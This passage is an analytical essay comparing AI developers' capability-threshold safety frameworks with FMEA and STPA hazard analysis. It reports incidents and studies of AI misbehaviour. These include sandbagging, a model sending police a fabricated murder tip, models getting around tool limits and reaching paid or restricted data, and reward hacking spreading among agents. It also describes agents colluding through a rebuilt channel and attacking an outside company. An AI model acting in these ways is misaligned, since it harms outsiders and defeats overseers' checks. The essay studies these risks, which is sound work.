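A company can also use a list to commit itself to a specific action when a model reaches a set threshold. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Without a threshold, managers would have to argue about whether to act at all, perhaps shortly before a launch, when delay is most expensive.

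The commitments are clearer about when a company must act than about how much it must do. GovAI notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's current policy separates its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It would have to announce the change, conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

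A published threshold also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Anyone can compare what OpenAI wrote about Astra in September 2026 with the definition it had published in April 2025, and see that OpenAI described two systems where the definition refers to "many".

This works less well for broad capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is one example. A company meets it if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together amount to a 9-fold improvement. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, so the improvement would be

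9 × 9 = 81-fold.

No single test of a model can measure this, and it is hard to know how fast progress would have been without AI. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the current version of the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing in which the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report is about a single model and the filing is about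 where the company's research is heading. The difference could matter because Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a *model* that crosses this threshold.

### How far the lists resemble an FMEA

OpenAI's table of Tracked Categories looks a lot like an FMEA worksheet. It lists each capability's threshold, associated harm and safeguards. The table below compares OpenAI's cybersecurity category with the train's doorway sensor, using the same illustrative scores as before.

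| FMEA column | Doorway sensor | Cybersecurity at the Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The sensor | The model and its tools |
| Function | Signal whether anything is blocking the doorway | Help users with software, including finding and fixing flaws |
| Failure mode | Reports a clear doorway when it is blocked | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems |
| Effect | Doors close on a passenger | Somebody, or the model itself, attacks military or industrial systems |
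| Severity | 8 out of 10 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Occurrence | 4 out of 10 | No score |
| Detection | 5 out of 10 | Evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards |
| Action | Test the beam before each closing | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |

Unlike the sensor, which is dangerous when it does its job badly, Astra is dangerous because it is very good at finding flaws, an ability a software company might want. If engineers specified the model's function as "find security flaws", the dangerous capability would meet the specification and so would not count as a failure mode.

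Changing the function to "help defenders find flaws and refuse to help attackers" makes the analogy work for safeguards, because helping an attacker is then a failure. A refusal can fail and a classifier can miss something, so developers could sensibly carry out an ordinary FMEA on those parts. But the entry on OpenAI's list is the capability itself, which the model has whether or not its safeguards work.

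Component faults and dangerous capabilities call for different remedies. An engineer can replace a faulty sensor without losing anything useful, but a developer who removes a model's ability to find security flaws also takes it away from defenders. OpenAI states that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability, and most of its safeguards control who can use a capability and for what. In the US Department of Defense's ranking of remedies, these safeguards are closer to safety devices than to designs that eliminate the hazard.

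A sensor that passes a well-designed test will probably work the same way on the train, but OpenAI treats any single round of testing a model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find better tools or ways of prompting it. A model may also deliberately do worse on tests, which developers call sandbagging. OpenAI has made sandbagging one of its Research Categories, and where it cannot overcome the problem, it plans to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities.

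Severity helps rank the rows in an FMEA, but on a capability list it mainly determines which capabilities are included. Developers therefore avoid a fault that Thomas found in FMEA, where analysts spend as much effort on harmless failures as on deadly ones. But a capability threshold doesn't include an estimate of how likely the harm is. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* goes further by committing signatories to estimate both the likelihood and the severity of each systemic risk.

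The most important difference between a capability list and an FMEA may be the starting point. FMEA analysts start with the parts of a machine, so they can claim to have covered every part they listed. A general-purpose model has no equivalent inventory of capabilities. Developers instead start with a severe harm and work back to the capabilities a model would need to cause it. Google DeepMind, for example, has described its critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. A capability list is therefore more like the bottom row of a fault tree than an FMEA, and it is only as complete as the threat models used to produce it.

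### Entries that are not capabilities

Some entries on the lists describe a situation or an outcome. The EU Code defines loss of control as a state in which people cannot reliably direct or stop a model. In STPA's terms this is close to a hazard, since it does no harm by itself but could lead to losses if the model then did something dangerous.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is also close to a hazard. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has at least a moderate ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers questions from the public and above it when it helps train its successor, so an evaluator would have to study the company as well as the model. Leveson and Thomas would probably still not call this a hazard, because they reserve the word for states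 a system should never enter, and Anthropic expects to operate in this state and manage the risk.

OpenAI's framework is the closest of the five documents to a catalogue of failures, with a separate row for each capability and level. Google DeepMind's critical levels are similar. Anthropic's policy is only partly a catalogue. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) addresses misalignment by setting out a threat model and then arguing for a series of claims, including that the "threat modeling is sufficient". The company therefore has to defend the completeness of the list, and reviewers can dispute it.

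SB 53 starts from deaths, injuries and property damage, but counts these losses only if they happen by one of its three routes. The EU Code comes closest to an analysis of losses. Companies first consider what harm people could suffer and then look for its sources, which include a model's capabilities, its tendencies, and circumstances such as its access to tools and how closely people supervise it. But a systemic risk must come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, so companies' search would probably not include a loss that an older model could cause just as easily.

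## Starting from unacceptable losses instead of dangerous capabilities

Analysts who use STPA decide which losses are unacceptable before they consider what the system can do. A death then counts as a loss whether it results from a new capability, an existing one, or a chain of ordinary events that requires no special capability.

### From values to losses

Leveson and Thomas derive losses in three steps. Analysts first list the stakeholders, such as users, customers and operators. The stakeholders then say what they value or want the system to achieve, such as human life or a supply of electricity. Finally, the analysts turn each value or goal into a loss, so "provide electricity" becomes "loss of power generation". Managers, customers or government regulations can also determine which losses to include.

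The description of a loss should not name a component or a cause. If a hospital listed "a patient dies because of a software error" as a loss, its analysts would probably look only for software errors. Leveson and Thomas also want analysts to record any losses they deliberately leave out, which lets readers object.

Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, analysed software that gives doctors alerts and reminders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They listed six losses: a patient dies or suffers serious harm, staff burn out, the VA's reputation suffers, the VA treats fewer patients, it finds it harder to work with other institutions, or it can no longer afford to provide care. Only the first is a safety matter in the ordinary sense, but the others can contribute to it. For example, if bad software drives staff away, too few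 may remain to look after patients properly.

### Four tests for a hazard

The analysts next look for hazards that could lead to these losses. As before, a hazard must be a state of the whole system, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something to prevent. Leveson and Thomas also require that its description not name a component-level cause.

The table applies the four tests to two statements about aircraft and two about AI. For the AI statements, the system is the whole service, including the model, its filters, the users' accounts and the staff who run it.

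| Statement | Whole system? | Loss in the worst case? | To be prevented? | No component cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is in flight | Yes | Arguably | No | Yes |
| A hydraulic line leaks | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
| The model is skilled at chemistry | No | Only if safeguards are also inadequate | No | No |
| People without authorisation obtain workable weapon instructions from the service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

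Skill at chemistry is not a hazard, because students and pharmacists want a model that knows chemistry, just as passengers want an aircraft that flies. The last statement is a better candidate for a hazard, although somebody still has to decide what "workable" means and who can authorise whom. It includes the words "from the service" because an AI company cannot control what is in old textbooks.

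The wording of a hazard affects what analysts look for. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component-level cause in the hazard makes other causes easy to overlook. If the hazard is "the model can design a weapon", analysts will concentrate on the model. Wording it as "people without authorisation obtain workable weapon instructions" should lead them to also consider a thief who copies the model, a researcher who shares a privileged account, and a user who pieces the instructions together from many harmless-looking answers.

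Analysts can turn a hazard into a constraint by reversing it. In this case, people without authorisation must *not* obtain the instructions. Analysts can also write a constraint for what must happen if someone does obtain them. For instance, the company must find out and warn the authorities in time to stop anyone from building the weapon. A company that thinks only about keeping a capability below a threshold could easily forget this second constraint.

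Leveson and Thomas also rule out words such as "unsafe" and "unintended" in descriptions of hazards. Analysts therefore couldn't list "the AI behaves in unintended ways" and would have to name the behaviour, such as "the AI changes its own monitoring software".

Some capabilities come closer to passing the tests. Few legitimate users need a model that can guide a beginner through making nerve gas, so a developer might reasonably want to prevent that ability altogether. If anyone can download the model, its developer no longer controls who uses it or whether they keep the filters, so the ability to give the instructions is almost the same as the hazard that people obtain them. A developer that runs the model only on its own computers has many more opportunities to stop the ability from leading to the hazard.

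The distinction also depends on how "hazard" is defined. Some safety engineers define it more broadly as any potential source of harm, which could include a dangerous capability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat CBRN capabilities as a "hazardous event" in an example of how to argue that an AI system is acceptably safe. Both usages are valid, but the narrower one is more useful here because it separates an ability from the circumstances in which it does harm.

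### A hospital agent, analysed both ways

Suppose a hospital gives a general-purpose AI agent access to its computers. The agent reads patients' records, orders drugs and books treatment, and doctors and pharmacists check some of its orders. Several of the agent's problems are adapted from studies of existing hospital software.

The model's developer would test it against a capability list. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might add a classifier to block dangerous questions about toxins and pathogens. If it was very good at finding security flaws, the developer might restrict its more advanced cyber functions. These precautions are sensible, particularly because someone could steal a doctor's password and misuse the agent. The developer might also examine whether the agent could pursue goals of its own. But the list would give the developer no reason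 to consider a patient who gets the wrong drug because of an ordinary mix-up.

An STPA team would start from the loss "a patient dies or suffers serious harm". Its hazards might include "a patient receives a treatment that is wrong for their condition" and "a patient does not receive a necessary treatment in time". Both pass the four tests. The team could then find causes like these:

- **A drug in the wrong place.** Thomas and colleagues describe a doctor who types a patient's other medication into a free-text note, where the alert software does not look for it. A language model can read such notes, so the agent might catch a dangerous combination that the older software would miss. But if the agent itself records drugs in notes, the alert software will still miss them when a doctor prescribes something else.
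- **A silent alert.** Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, considers what happens if a drug's internal code changes and nobody updates the rule that reminds doctors to order a blood test. The alert never appears, and the IT team may assume from the silence that the rule is working. The agent could make the same assumption and keep renewing the prescription for every patient on the drug.
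- **Alerts that look alike.** At the VA, the alert for a deadly drug combination may look the same as one for something trivial. Staff override about 90% of alerts, although this figure includes messages that have only an "OK" button. An agent that learned from their decisions might dismiss the serious alerts too.
- **A safeguard that blocks treatment.** A patient arrives with suspected poisoning, and the agent asks the model about the toxin. The developer's classifier blocks the question, and treatment starts late.

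None of these requires a dangerous capability, and in each case every component could be working as specified. In the poisoning case, the danger comes from a precaution that the developer took because of its capability list. A more capable agent might even help with the silent alert, since it could notice that a patient was overdue for a blood test.

Problems with such software are common even without an agent. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction in the previous year. At the VA, three or four people maintain about 4,000 rules and mostly learn that one is broken when a doctor chooses to report it.

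The STPA team would miss things too. An analysis that started only from "patient harmed" could leave out somebody using the agent to learn how to grow a pathogen, because that might not harm any of the hospital's patients. The team would need to add a loss such as "people outside the hospital die". Thomas and colleagues say their lists are not exhaustive. They also got many of their scenarios from interviews with experts, so it is hard to know how much of what they found came from the method and how much the experts already knew.

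Few software teams do this kind of analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models to automate part of a modified STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps. A language model could probably produce a fairly good list of stakeholders and losses for a hospital, but it would be less likely to detect that nobody there had updated the rule for the blood test.

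### Mass death and the loss of correction

A defender of capability lists could reasonably object that the lists are for catastrophes, and that hospitals and medical regulators already deal with wrong prescriptions. The exercise is therefore worth repeating with catastrophic losses.

If the unacceptable loss is "thousands of people die within a few months", one hazard is that people without authorisation obtain workable weapon instructions. The two approaches largely agree here, since analysts who considered how that might happen would soon want to test what weapons information the model can provide.

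Another hazard is that many hospitals give patients the same wrong treatment at the same time. Suppose 3,000 hospitals use agents built on one model, and an update makes the agents misread the code for a common drug. If one patient dies at each hospital, 3,000 people die, but each hospital sees only one death and may not suspect the agent. These deaths would meet OpenAI's standard for severity, but no list of dangerous capabilities includes ordering drugs. The hazard would also fit none of the three routes in California's SB 53, and a company that signed the EU Code might exclude it on the grounds that it isn't specific to the most advanced models.

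Health authorities might well notice the pattern before thousands of people died. They would be more likely to if somebody had identified this hazard in advance and arranged for hospitals to report deaths involving the agent to one place.

It is not obvious whether society losing the ability to correct its AI systems is a loss or a hazard. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports one view that losing control of AI is a harm in itself, and a more common view that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. The paper's own examples of losses include human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control.

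If losing control of AI systems is classified only as a hazard, it matters because of what the systems might do next, whereas classifying it as a loss gives people reason to prevent it even if the systems run everything well. A reasonable compromise is to treat a temporary inability to correct AI as a hazard and a permanent one as a loss. People who can never again change the systems that govern their lives have lost something most of them value, even if nobody dies.

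Either way, one state to prevent is society depending on an AI system that nobody can switch off or replace without serious harm. The hospital could reach this state gradually, as it retires its old ordering software and loses the staff who knew how to work without the agent. After five years, going a day without the agent would harm more patients than the agent's mistakes do. If banks, power companies and government offices do the same, a country may be unable to correct its AI systems even though none of them has resisted correction.

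Barrett and colleagues distinguish this kind of passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, from active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines that oversight. Tests for deception or sabotage are useful against active loss of control, but to guard against the passive kind, a hospital would do better to practise working without the agent and keep enough staff who can do so.

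### Is a list of losses any better?

A list of losses can also be incomplete, but it can be short and people often agree on it, because it depends on what they value rather than on what a new model can do.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) gives some support to this reply but also shows its limits. In its exercise, one team defended an AI-controlled swarm of drones that watched the edge of a military base, and another planned attacks on it. Both used versions of STPA adapted for security. Although they were opponents, the teams listed the same four losses: death or injury, damage to property, failure to defend the base, and a leak of sensitive information.

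The attackers and defenders agreed less about how these losses could happen. The defenders missed the hazard "drone becomes uncontrollable", which the attackers had listed, and failed to anticipate 11 of the attackers' 21 planned attacks. Walsh and colleagues judged 10 of the 21 attacks at least partly successful. So even a good list of losses is only a starting point, and most of what analysts miss is likely to be in the later steps, when they work out how the losses could happen.

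A badly written list of losses can also turn into a checklist. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) adapts STPA to AI ethics and applies it to a tool that shortlists job applicants. For transparency alone, it gives eight example losses and eleven hazards. One loss is that documentation of the test data is missing, and the matching hazard is that nobody obtained the documentation. The hazard almost repeats the loss, and the remedy is to keep the documents. Missing documentation matters mainly because it could hide something worse, such as a tool that unfairly rejects good applicants. Starting from unfair rejection would give analysts much more to investigate.

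The objection is therefore correct but not very damaging. A list of losses can help people notice omissions in a list of capabilities, as with the 3,000 hospitals, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Can broad losses guide anyone?

"Prevent mass death" is too general a goal for an engineer to act on. Leveson and Thomas deal with this problem by breaking hazards into more specific ones. For example, they start with the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. To prevent it, engineers must control the aircraft's deceleration, acceleration and steering, so one more specific hazard is too little deceleration after landing. That hazard leads to a requirement engineers can design for, which is that the aircraft slow down at a certain rate within a certain number of seconds.

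The hospital could do the same. To prevent wrong treatments, it needs to control what the agent knows about a patient's other drugs. It could therefore require the agent to enter every drug in the structured medication list and not only in a note.

This is much harder for the developer of the underlying model, who may not know that the hospital exists. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to feasibly assess its risks without defining the conditions in which it will operate. The paper recommends borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions a system is designed to handle.

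A hospital can write such a description, but a company that sells a model for almost any purpose cannot without giving up some of those purposes. The objection therefore mostly holds for developers that release a general-purpose model, but largely not for organisations that use AI for a particular purpose.

### Whose losses count?

Stakeholders may want different things. The VA has a rule that automatically updates the weight doctors use to calculate doses whenever someone weighs the patient. Hospital ward staff value it because doctors often forget to enter the weight. Cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy. If a patient is weighed at a family doctor's visit, the rule changes the dosing weight, and staff have to review the chemotherapy plan by hand.

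Both groups want to avoid the same loss, harm to patients, but they disagree about the rule. Many conflicts are probably like this, and an analysis can expose them early enough for someone to find a solution, such as a separate weight for chemotherapy. In other conflicts, the parties may disagree about which loss matters more, as when a hospital wants to treat more patients and a nurse is close to burning out. Stakeholders can rank their losses, but STPA has no rule for choosing between conflicting rankings.

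This objection is valid, but it applies equally to capability lists. OpenAI and the EU Code disagreed on whether manipulation belonged among the most serious risks. A list of losses at least makes it easier to see which values such a decision depends on.

A more serious problem is that a developer's losses differ from society's. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an AI company's internal use of its own models and listed six losses from the developer's point of view: intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and control over the company's own infrastructure and code. The list does not include loss of life. They concede that this appears to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the company's losses with society's would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements.

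That is a fair reason to analyse the company separately, but somebody also has to analyse the losses to society. If thieves copied a powerful model, the company would lose valuable property, while everyone else would face a dangerous tool in unknown hands. A company that considered only its own losses might spend too little on preventing this.

The best reply is that STPA doesn't require analysts to use the losses a developer chooses. A government can set them, as California partly did when it wrote deaths and injuries into SB 53. But STPA doesn't give anyone the power to make a developer accept losses that others set, and developers now make many of these decisions themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI only 25% for outside validation of its risk models because the company approves them internally. The objection holds until someone outside the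 developer can add losses to the list and check how the developer addresses them.

### Can anyone measure a loss in advance?

Before release, a developer can test a model's capabilities but cannot count the deaths it might cause. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy for risk and notes that a risk model covering every scenario would be extremely difficult to build. It also recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them. A threshold defined only as "could contribute to mass death" would not meet that standard.

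Analysts can reply that they don't need to measure the loss, because they can test for the hazards that lead to it. Before the hospital's agent treats anyone, staff could test it on invented patients whose other drugs appear only in notes. They could also change a drug's code to see whether anybody notices, or switch the agent off for a day to see how well the hospital copes. These tests have clear results, and some test the hospital's staff and software as much as the model.

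Capability tests also have limited reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the science of evaluating advanced models is not fully mature and, as OpenAI does, that tests usually give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

But the hospital can rehearse only because it knows how it will use the agent. A developer cannot rehearse every use of a general-purpose model before releasing it, though it can test whether the model can help with a biological weapon. Nobody has a good substitute for capability tests when deciding whether to release such a model, so this objection is stronger than the others.

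This is a reason to keep testing capabilities, but not to start from them. Developers already work back from severe harms when they choose which capabilities to test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets thresholds by how much a model would increase someone's ability to cause severe harm beyond what existing tools allow. After choosing a harm, a developer could also look for ways it could happen without a dangerous capability. Some of these would lead to new tests of the model, and others would need tests that only a customer, such as a hospital, could run.

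## Whether a list can capture risks that come from general capability

A developer could add "orders the wrong drugs" to its capability list and so deal with the 3,000 hospitals, but somebody would soon think of another disaster that the list leaves out. According to the argument from generality, this would never end, because no list is long enough for a system that can do almost anything. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

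1. A list guards only against routes to loss that pass through one of its items.
2. A generally capable system can reach serious losses by combining ordinary abilities.
3. Nobody can write down all the routes, because nobody fixes the system's uses and surroundings in advance.
4. Therefore any list leaves out some serious risks.

The conclusion implies that a list will omit some serious risks because the capability behind them is general. This is a stronger claim than saying that every list is incomplete.

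The argument has a gap, though. Even if nobody can write down all the routes, every serious one might still pass through an item on the list. Similarly, two guards could watch every car leaving an island by its only two bridges without knowing every journey the cars might make.

### A false tip about a murder

An incident in 2026 fits all three premises, except that the harm was slight. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page mentioned the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

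Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the list of forbidden actions in the model's instructions. The model was never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The list did not forbid submitting forms, though a careful reader might count a false murder tip as destructive.

The model only needed to read a page, write a plausible sentence and fill in a form. The pages were random, so the testers could hardly have foreseen this one. Banning all forms would also have stopped the model from using a library catalogue.

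The incident also shows that the first premise is slightly too strong, because some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, work against causes that nobody has listed. According to the police, the tip was flagged as spam and went no further. Spam filters are meant to stop junk of every kind, so they can catch an AI's invented tip even if nobody has thought of that danger.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of incident. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

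*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred, and that its review was ongoing. The incidents therefore show that models can combine ordinary abilities in ways nobody wanted, but not how often this happens. The second premise requires that such combinations lead to serious losses, which the incidents don't show.

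### Counting combinations

Arithmetic can make the second premise look stronger than it is. Suppose a model has just 20 abilities, such as translating, searching the web, writing code and filling in forms. These can form

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs

and

20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 sets of three,

before anyone considers where the model is working or for whom. A developer that tested each ability separately would run 20 tests and leave 1,330 combinations untested.

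Most combinations are harmless. A model that can translate, write verse and add up a column of figures is not a threat. These numbers therefore do not show how many combinations are dangerous. If one in a thousand sets of three were dangerous, there would be about one to find, but if the rate were one in a million, there would probably be none.

The total also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. If an analyst splits each ability in two, the same model has 40 abilities, 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, but it is no more dangerous. A large number of combinations does not in itself indicate danger, since office workers also have at least 20 abilities and few employers worry about the sets of three.

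The numbers show that testing every combination is impractical, so analysts need a way to decide where to look. Engineers who use FMEA have the same problem with combinations of failures.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing a model alone can badly underestimate what it will do in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which AI agents cheat on a task to pass an automated check.

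Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or treat particular test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem, and it cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

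In the team conditions, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. In most versions, each entry was labeled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not.

Vaid registered 17 experiments in advance and ran them with 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model that submitted work as one agent. The experiments covered six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on a single one, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When that model worked alone, 7% of its agents cheated. Exposure to other agents' cheating made a large difference:

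| Setting | Cheated after exposure | Cheated without it |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a shared record | 94%, after seeing an accepted cheat | 4%, after seeing only honest work |
| New problem with an empty record, in the same conversation | 70%, after an accepted cheat on the first problem | 32%, after an empty record on the first problem |
| Network of 256 agents | 44%, with a cheating neighbour | 2%, with no cheating neighbour |

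Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. In the networks, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, the share was only 12% after those rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the cheating does not always carry over to other problems.

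Some of the cheating had a cause other than contact between agents. In the first round, before the record contained any work, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. They had been told in one sentence of their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence. Agents working alone with the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

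A developer could therefore have discovered much of this with one agent at a time. In several of the experiments, the "teammates" existed only in a planted record. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Giving one agent a fake record takes little effort, but somebody has to think of doing it, as with testing the Mars lander's software with an intermittent signal.

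The study is good evidence that a safe result for one agent may not hold for a team, but it is weaker evidence for the argument from generality. The agents only had to write programs, and the worst outcome was wrong answers to exercises. An accepted cheat had the same effect on two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect seems to depend more on what agents see and how developers trained them than on how many things they can do.

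### Groups of agents outside the experiment

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind project in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the trick for exploiting it spread through a shared library. Within another 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved. Some agents were reluctant to use the trick at first but did so under competitive pressure.

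A similar episode at OpenAI harmed outsiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a timeline that starts weeks earlier. OpenAI had accidentally given some models impossible tasks during training, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

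It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the agents would probably not have found the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board may mostly have helped agents that were misbehaving anyway.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It describes three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together, and in *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, such as when sellers who should compete agree on a price.

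A group of AI agents could have a dangerous capability that none of its members has, so checking each agent against a capability list could miss it. Suppose one company's agent can imitate any writing style but has nobody to write to, and another company's agent has access to a bank's customer records but writes badly. Neither could run a convincing fraud alone, so both might pass a test for fraud. Together they could send every customer a letter that seems to come from the bank.

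This is more a reason to change what developers test than a reason to give up lists. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing groups of agents for dangerous capabilities such as manipulation and collusion. They also list seven factors that make failures more likely, such as hidden information and feedback loops, and acknowledge that the list may not be exhaustive. But a developer can only test the groups it can assemble, and it may never have access to another company's agent.

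### Losing influence without a dangerous model

The most serious risk that a capability list might miss could build up over decades without any attack or cheating. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the main systems of society and eventually lead to an existential catastrophe. It argues that this could happen without hostile AI or any single transformative advance in AI capabilities.

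Suppose banks, employers, newspapers and ministries each replace most of their staff with AI because it is cheaper and usually better. Each decision seems sensible, and the systems only do routine work such as assessing loans and answering letters. But the people replaced have less money and fewer ways to influence what those institutions do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar route, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic needs. It notes that no single agent or event causes the loss, and that much of the prevention would therefore come "downstream", in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

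If this argument is right, ordinary abilities can cause a catastrophic loss without involving any item on the list, which is the kind of case the argument from generality depends on. The hospital that could no longer manage without its agent is a small-scale example of such a loss.

However, this argument is about the future, so it can't be tested the way Vaid tested cheating. A critical paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That seems reasonable at the moment. It is probably more doubtful that voters and governments would do too little for years to tax AI, restrict it or share out its profits, which the scenarios also assume. Voters and governments might fail to do enough, because each year's changes would be small and the people who gained from them would resist intervention.

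If the worst outcome could come from AI that passes every safety test, a government that relies on those tests has left out something important. A defender of capability lists could fairly reply that unemployment is a matter for governments and that nobody expects a developer's tests to deal with it, but would then be conceding that the tests do not cover this risk.

### Catastrophes may need a few hard steps

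The best reply to the argument from generality uses the earlier example of the island with two bridges. Planning for a biological attack may start in countless ways, but every attack requires obtaining a pathogen, producing enough of it and releasing it. A list that covers the hard steps would cover every route that needs them, including routes nobody has imagined.

CSIS uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is the money, skill, materials and access they already have, and AI may add some rungs to it. A novice and a state laboratory can therefore use the same model and have very different chances of reaching the gate.

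The evidence from biology mostly supports this. In one study CSIS cites, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used an advanced model as well as the internet. If one in ten would have succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would have succeeded with the model. But when 153 people did practical work in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed all the steps. Researchers have since used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they made and tested were viable. These researchers were experts, though, with specially trained models and a well-equipped laboratory.

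Those models are old now, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do today. The physical steps are still necessary, and society can guard some of them without testing any model. Firms that make DNA to order can check what a customer orders, whether the design came from an AI or a textbook. The United States published a framework for this in 2023, but CSIS notes that an update due in August 2025 is still unfinished.

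A simple calculation shows how much the reply could achieve. Suppose 90% of the risk of catastrophe comes from routes that require a listed step, and safeguards stop 95% of attempts at that step. If the total risk was 10 units, the remaining risk is

(9 × 0.05) + 1 = 1.45 units.

The list has removed more than 85% of the risk, however many routes there were. About two thirds of the remaining risk comes from routes the list doesn't cover. With these invented numbers, a list is extremely useful but still leaves out a serious risk, so the reply and the argument from generality can both be right. The disagreement is about how much of the original risk came from the listed routes. The example assumes 90%, but nobody knows the real figure.

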